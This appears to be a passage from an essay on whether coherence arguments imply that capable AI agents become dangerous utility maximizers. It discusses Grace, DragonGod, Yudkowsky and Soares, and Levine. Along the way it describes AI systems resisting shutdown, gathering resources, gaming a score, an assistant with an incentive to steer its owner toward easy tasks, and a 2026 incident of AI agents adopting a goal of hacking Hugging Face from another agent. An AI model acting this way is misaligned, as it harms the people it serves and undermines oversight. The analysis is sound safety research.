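To exploit a flaw in an agent's preferences, somebody has to know about it, want to profit from it and be able to make the offers. If a machine has circular preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can take advantage of it. The example of the three pizza streets involved no swindler, but it did depend on particular prices. Consistent preferences protect an agent only from this narrow kind of exploitation. Fraudsters can still exploit a consistent agent with false information, employers with economic power and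 armies with threats.

Some successful institutions can still have circular preferences. Company boards usually decide by majority vote, which can produce a circle in the same way as the diner's rule of judging pizzas on three counts. Democracies can cycle through policies in a similar way as governments change. These examples are weak evidence about machines, because a board may never vote on its options in a damaging order, and voting has other benefits. But they suggest that strong competition can leave this kind of flaw in place.

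Consistency also requires computation. A machine that keeps track of 30 yes-or-no facts must distinguish over a billion possible states of the world, and working out an action's expected utility exactly may involve all of them. The machine doesn't have to do this calculation explicitly, but a shortcut that always led to the same choices would have solved the same hard problem. To reduce the computation, the machine can use a coarser description of the world and ignore some differences that may matter, or it can settle for an approximation.

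The economist Modibo Camara showed in 2022 that some simple utility functions are easy to maximize, but that for many others no practical method produces choices that both satisfy the axioms and come close to maximizing the function. An agent with such a function may have to choose between satisfying the axioms and getting more of what it wants.

Robert, the hospital administrator, faced a small version of this problem. With 40 indivisible programmes, he would have more than a trillion combinations to consider. His quick rule of always buying the affordable programme with the lowest cost per life saved 13 people instead of 20. The rule is consistent, because it always picks the affordable combination that maximizes a function in which each programme counts for more than all the programmes below it on the list combined. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the programme he bought scores 4 and the two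 he should have bought score 3 together. His choices therefore fit a utility function, but he still wasted seven lives because he cares about a different one.

Greater intelligence does not necessarily make consistency easier. Psychologists have found that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms in situations where people violate them. A mind that notices more differences between situations can have more preferences, and so has more opportunities to contradict itself.

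Capable agents will therefore plausibly avoid waste in the situations they often meet, especially where the stakes are high or someone is looking for a weakness. They will probably not avoid all exposure to waste.

### Grace's case for a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mainly responds to Shah's objection that every behaviour fits some utility function. She argues that even if this is true, coherence arguments can make some behaviours more likely than others, without guaranteeing them, because an agent that looks consistent from outside may still be in conflict inside.

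In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for less than it first got for $5. An observer could say that the program likes agreeing to offers. But if its choices actually come from a preference for better memberships and for having money, and it weighs the two differently in each comparison, then it is giving away money it wants and has a reason to change.

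Grace admits that it's not obvious what internal preferences are, since people often define preferences by behaviour. She describes two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars behave the same way for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

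Grace describes three ways such conflicts could lead to change. The agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may make it more consistent, or it may lose out to more consistent rivals. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which Grace is the main author, an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the flaw and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must also be big enough to be worth its attention, and the agent must treat that loss as a reason to change.

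When the makers correct an agent, they may be aiming at something other than consistency. Suppose you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your assistant then buys you one for $15 because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The assistant may be consistent, but together you have paid $2 more than you had to, so you would want to give it your own prices. AI Impacts notes that it is unclear whether consistency adds anything to this motive.

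*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives two reasons to expect agents that resemble utility maximizers. Competition may eliminate agents that pay to end up back where they started, and reinforcement learning, the main method of training AI agents, scores their behavior with a single number. Both reasons have limits, which the survey helps to explain. It calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. It also points out that agents often don't adopt the reward they were trained on as their goal, especially in conditions that differ from their training.

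Training also only corrects waste that occurs during training and lowers the score, just as evolution left Omohundro's bird unprepared for car bumpers.

Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She observes that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years, though a computer that can rewrite itself might change much faster. Tests on language models are also inconclusive, because larger models looked more consistent in one study but not in another.

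### Which way to repair an inconsistency

Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It has four apples. It swaps two of them for $1 each, then swaps the $2 for one apple, leaving it with three. It was indifferent to both swaps, so by its own comparisons three apples are as good as four. Further swaps of this kind would make any number of apples as good as any other. The agent could conclude that its prices need fixing or, equally, that losing an apple doesn't matter.

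The first conclusion holds only if the agent gives more weight to its direct preference for four apples over three than to the comparisons that contradict it, as most people would. Grace guesses that inconsistent creatures often want to reform in practice, but she isn't sure that they should want to by their own standards.

Even an agent that wants to fix its circular preferences may have no obvious way to do it. The diner can break her circle by reversing any one of her three preferences, and each choice puts a different pizza at the top. If she ranks onion first, pineapple second and mushroom third, she will pay to swap mushroom for onion, which is a change for the worse by the standards of her earlier self, who preferred mushroom. A machine with circular preferences would have the same problem in designing its successor, because any consistent successor would sometimes spend resources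 to go against one of the machine's preferences.

Grace expects a reformed agent to end up close to where it started. If it was indifferent to buying red balls at any price between 10 and 15 blue ones, it will probably settle on something like 12, and it is unlikely to develop an unrelated new desire. She also expects it to pursue its goals more forcefully because it no longer works against itself, as an unreformed agent does. She compares the unreformed agent to a company that keeps rotating three chief executives with different plans. Her prediction about where the agent will settle is convincing for prices that vary within a range, but it gives less guidance about circular preferences, which have no middle to settle on.

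An agent can also remove waste without adopting a utility function. The prizewinner can stop paying for pointless swaps by remembering what she turned down, and a resolute diner can keep her cent without changing her tastes. Which repair an agent makes depends on how it works and on what is easiest to change.

In *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, the pseudonymous DragonGod (2023) goes further and suggests that maximizing one fixed utility function may be an unnatural way for any intelligent system to work. On this view, people, animals and trained neural networks have values that influence their decisions in particular contexts. One commenter thought that such agents would gradually remove the conflicts they noticed among their current values, but wouldn't want to become utility maximizers in every respect, because that would require changes those values oppose.

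The best reply came from a commenter who said that such agents might still build utility maximizers, just as people are now trying to build new kinds of AI. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a capable system directly, and that the search methods that produce capable systems don't produce maximizers. The commenter responded that one could take any capable mind, have it score possible plans and always carry out the highest-scoring one. That would be inefficient, and for most goals a very bad idea, but it doesn't look impossible.

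### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares use the theorems for a more modest purpose in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*. They argue that a mind that does anything difficult very well must both predict what will happen and steer towards some outcomes and away from others. Good predictors with the same information will tend to agree because there is only one world to predict, but good steerers need not agree on where to go, because that is a free choice.

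Scoring a prediction fairly takes some care. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue. If her score is the probability she gave to whatever turned out to be true, an honest report earns her $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) Claiming to be certain earns her 0.8, so she should exaggerate. If her score is the logarithm of that probability, and she reports $q$ when she believes $p$, her average score is

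$$p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q),$$

which is highest when $q = p$. Logarithms have a further advantage. The chance that it is blue and dry outside is the chance that it is blue times the chance that it is dry if it is blue, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. So she gets the same total whether we ask her one large question or two small ones. Destinations have no comparable scoring rule.

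Yudkowsky and Soares support this division with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, but that theorem takes probabilities as given, so it can't explain why a good mind should have any. Savage's theorem or Wald's would fit better. The main point hardly needs a theorem, because one can score forecasts without assuming anything about preferences, and two equally skilled agents can want different things. If an agent's preferences have gaps, its goals correspond to a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and its skill doesn't determine which set. According to the supplement, some looseness in the definition of inefficiency doesn't affect the argument.

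There is also separate evidence that capable agents must predict well. If you connect a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would have to track what causes what. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that makes this precise. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent chooses nearly optimally after every such change, an observer who knows its utility function can use its choices to work out an approximate model of causes and effects.

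The method relies on finding the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose one treatment cures only illness A and another only illness B, and the agent can't tell which illness a patient has. An experimenter raises the chance of A, and the agent switches to the first treatment when that chance passes 40 per cent. If the agent cares equally about all patients, then 0.4 times its estimate of the first treatment's success rate must equal 0.6 times its estimate of the second's, so it considers the first treatment 1.5 times as effective against A as the second is against B.

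But an agent that thought the treatments equally effective and cared one and a half times as much about curing A would switch at the same point. So we can't work out both an agent's beliefs and its goals from its behaviour alone. Levine notes that this is impossible even in principle without further assumptions.

Prediction and steering can happen in the same part of a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction requires steering. To predict the results of an experiment, a physicist may have to build new equipment and change her plans when she discovers halfway through that she needs stronger magnets.

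### From a utility function to a dangerous goal

Being a utility maximizer doesn't by itself imply that an agent will gather resources and resist shutdown, though people who use the coherence argument to warn about AI usually claim that it will. An agent that never moves can be described as maximizing a utility function over histories, and so can a trading program that gives weight to obeying the law.

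Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep one house standing. The house has a one in a thousand chance of falling down, and each unit of resources the machine takes halves the remaining chance. If taking resources doesn't count against the machine by its own standards, it will always have a reason to take more, even though its goal is small. Now suppose instead that each unit it takes counts against it by 0.0001, where losing the house counts as 1.

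| Unit of resources | Gain from a safer house | Gain after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| Second | 0.00025 | 0.00015 |
| Third | 0.000125 | 0.000025 |
| Fourth | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

This machine stops after three units. Both machines maximize expected utility and neither wastes anything, so we can't tell from the criterion of waste which to expect.

The fact that a utility function can represent an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent is dangerous without further assumptions. Its goals must concern the world outside its task, more resources must nearly always help with them, and little else it cares about can hold it back. It must also be able to act on these goals, and people must want something different. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* mentions the chess program Stockfish, which steers a chessboard better than any human. Stockfish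 wins by choosing among legal moves, and playing better doesn't give it goals beyond the board.

Support for the extra premises has to come from how people build and use AI. One argument is that results are easier to score than conduct. A trading firm knows its profits every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, so training may favour goals about profit over respect for the law. Critics of the coherence argument replied in 2025 and 2026 that companies have good reasons to want restrained machines, just as they want staff who ask permission. A company might train one trading program for profit, then train a second to imitate the first while obeying the law. This would roughly double the number of training runs, and it wouldn't help if the first program were already dangerous. The critics also conceded that companies racing one another might not bother.

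Yudkowsky and Soares base their warning on more than consistency. They argue that making an AI more capable automatically improves its predictions, because errors can be corrected against what happens, but doesn't automatically point it towards what people consider good. No simple score measures that, or at least none that would still work once an AI learned to game it. This argument would be about as strong even if capable agents had gaps in their preferences.

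An agent doesn't need one lasting ranking of all outcomes to do harm. Levine cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, gave it to them. An agent that adopts whatever goal it comes across can be dangerous while pursuing that goal, even if its goals over a month fit no single ranking.

The doubts about completeness also matter to designers. Suppose an assistant earns 5 points a day for easy tasks and 3 for hard ones, and wants as many points as possible over time. It will do each task well, but it has a reason to persuade its owner to set easy ones. Suppose instead that it ranks different ways of doing the same series of tasks but has no preference between different series, however well it does each. It would still try to do each task well, but would have no reason to influence which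 task came next. This extends the idea behind Thornley's proposal for agents that don't resist shutdown.

No single utility function fits an assistant with gaps in its preferences. If the first premise of the coherence argument were true, such an assistant would be liable to follow dominated strategies, and one might expect its makers, or the assistant itself, to fill the gaps. But if it can protect itself by remembering which options it has turned down, nobody needs to fill the gaps to avoid waste. It is still unclear how to train a large model to have such preferences.
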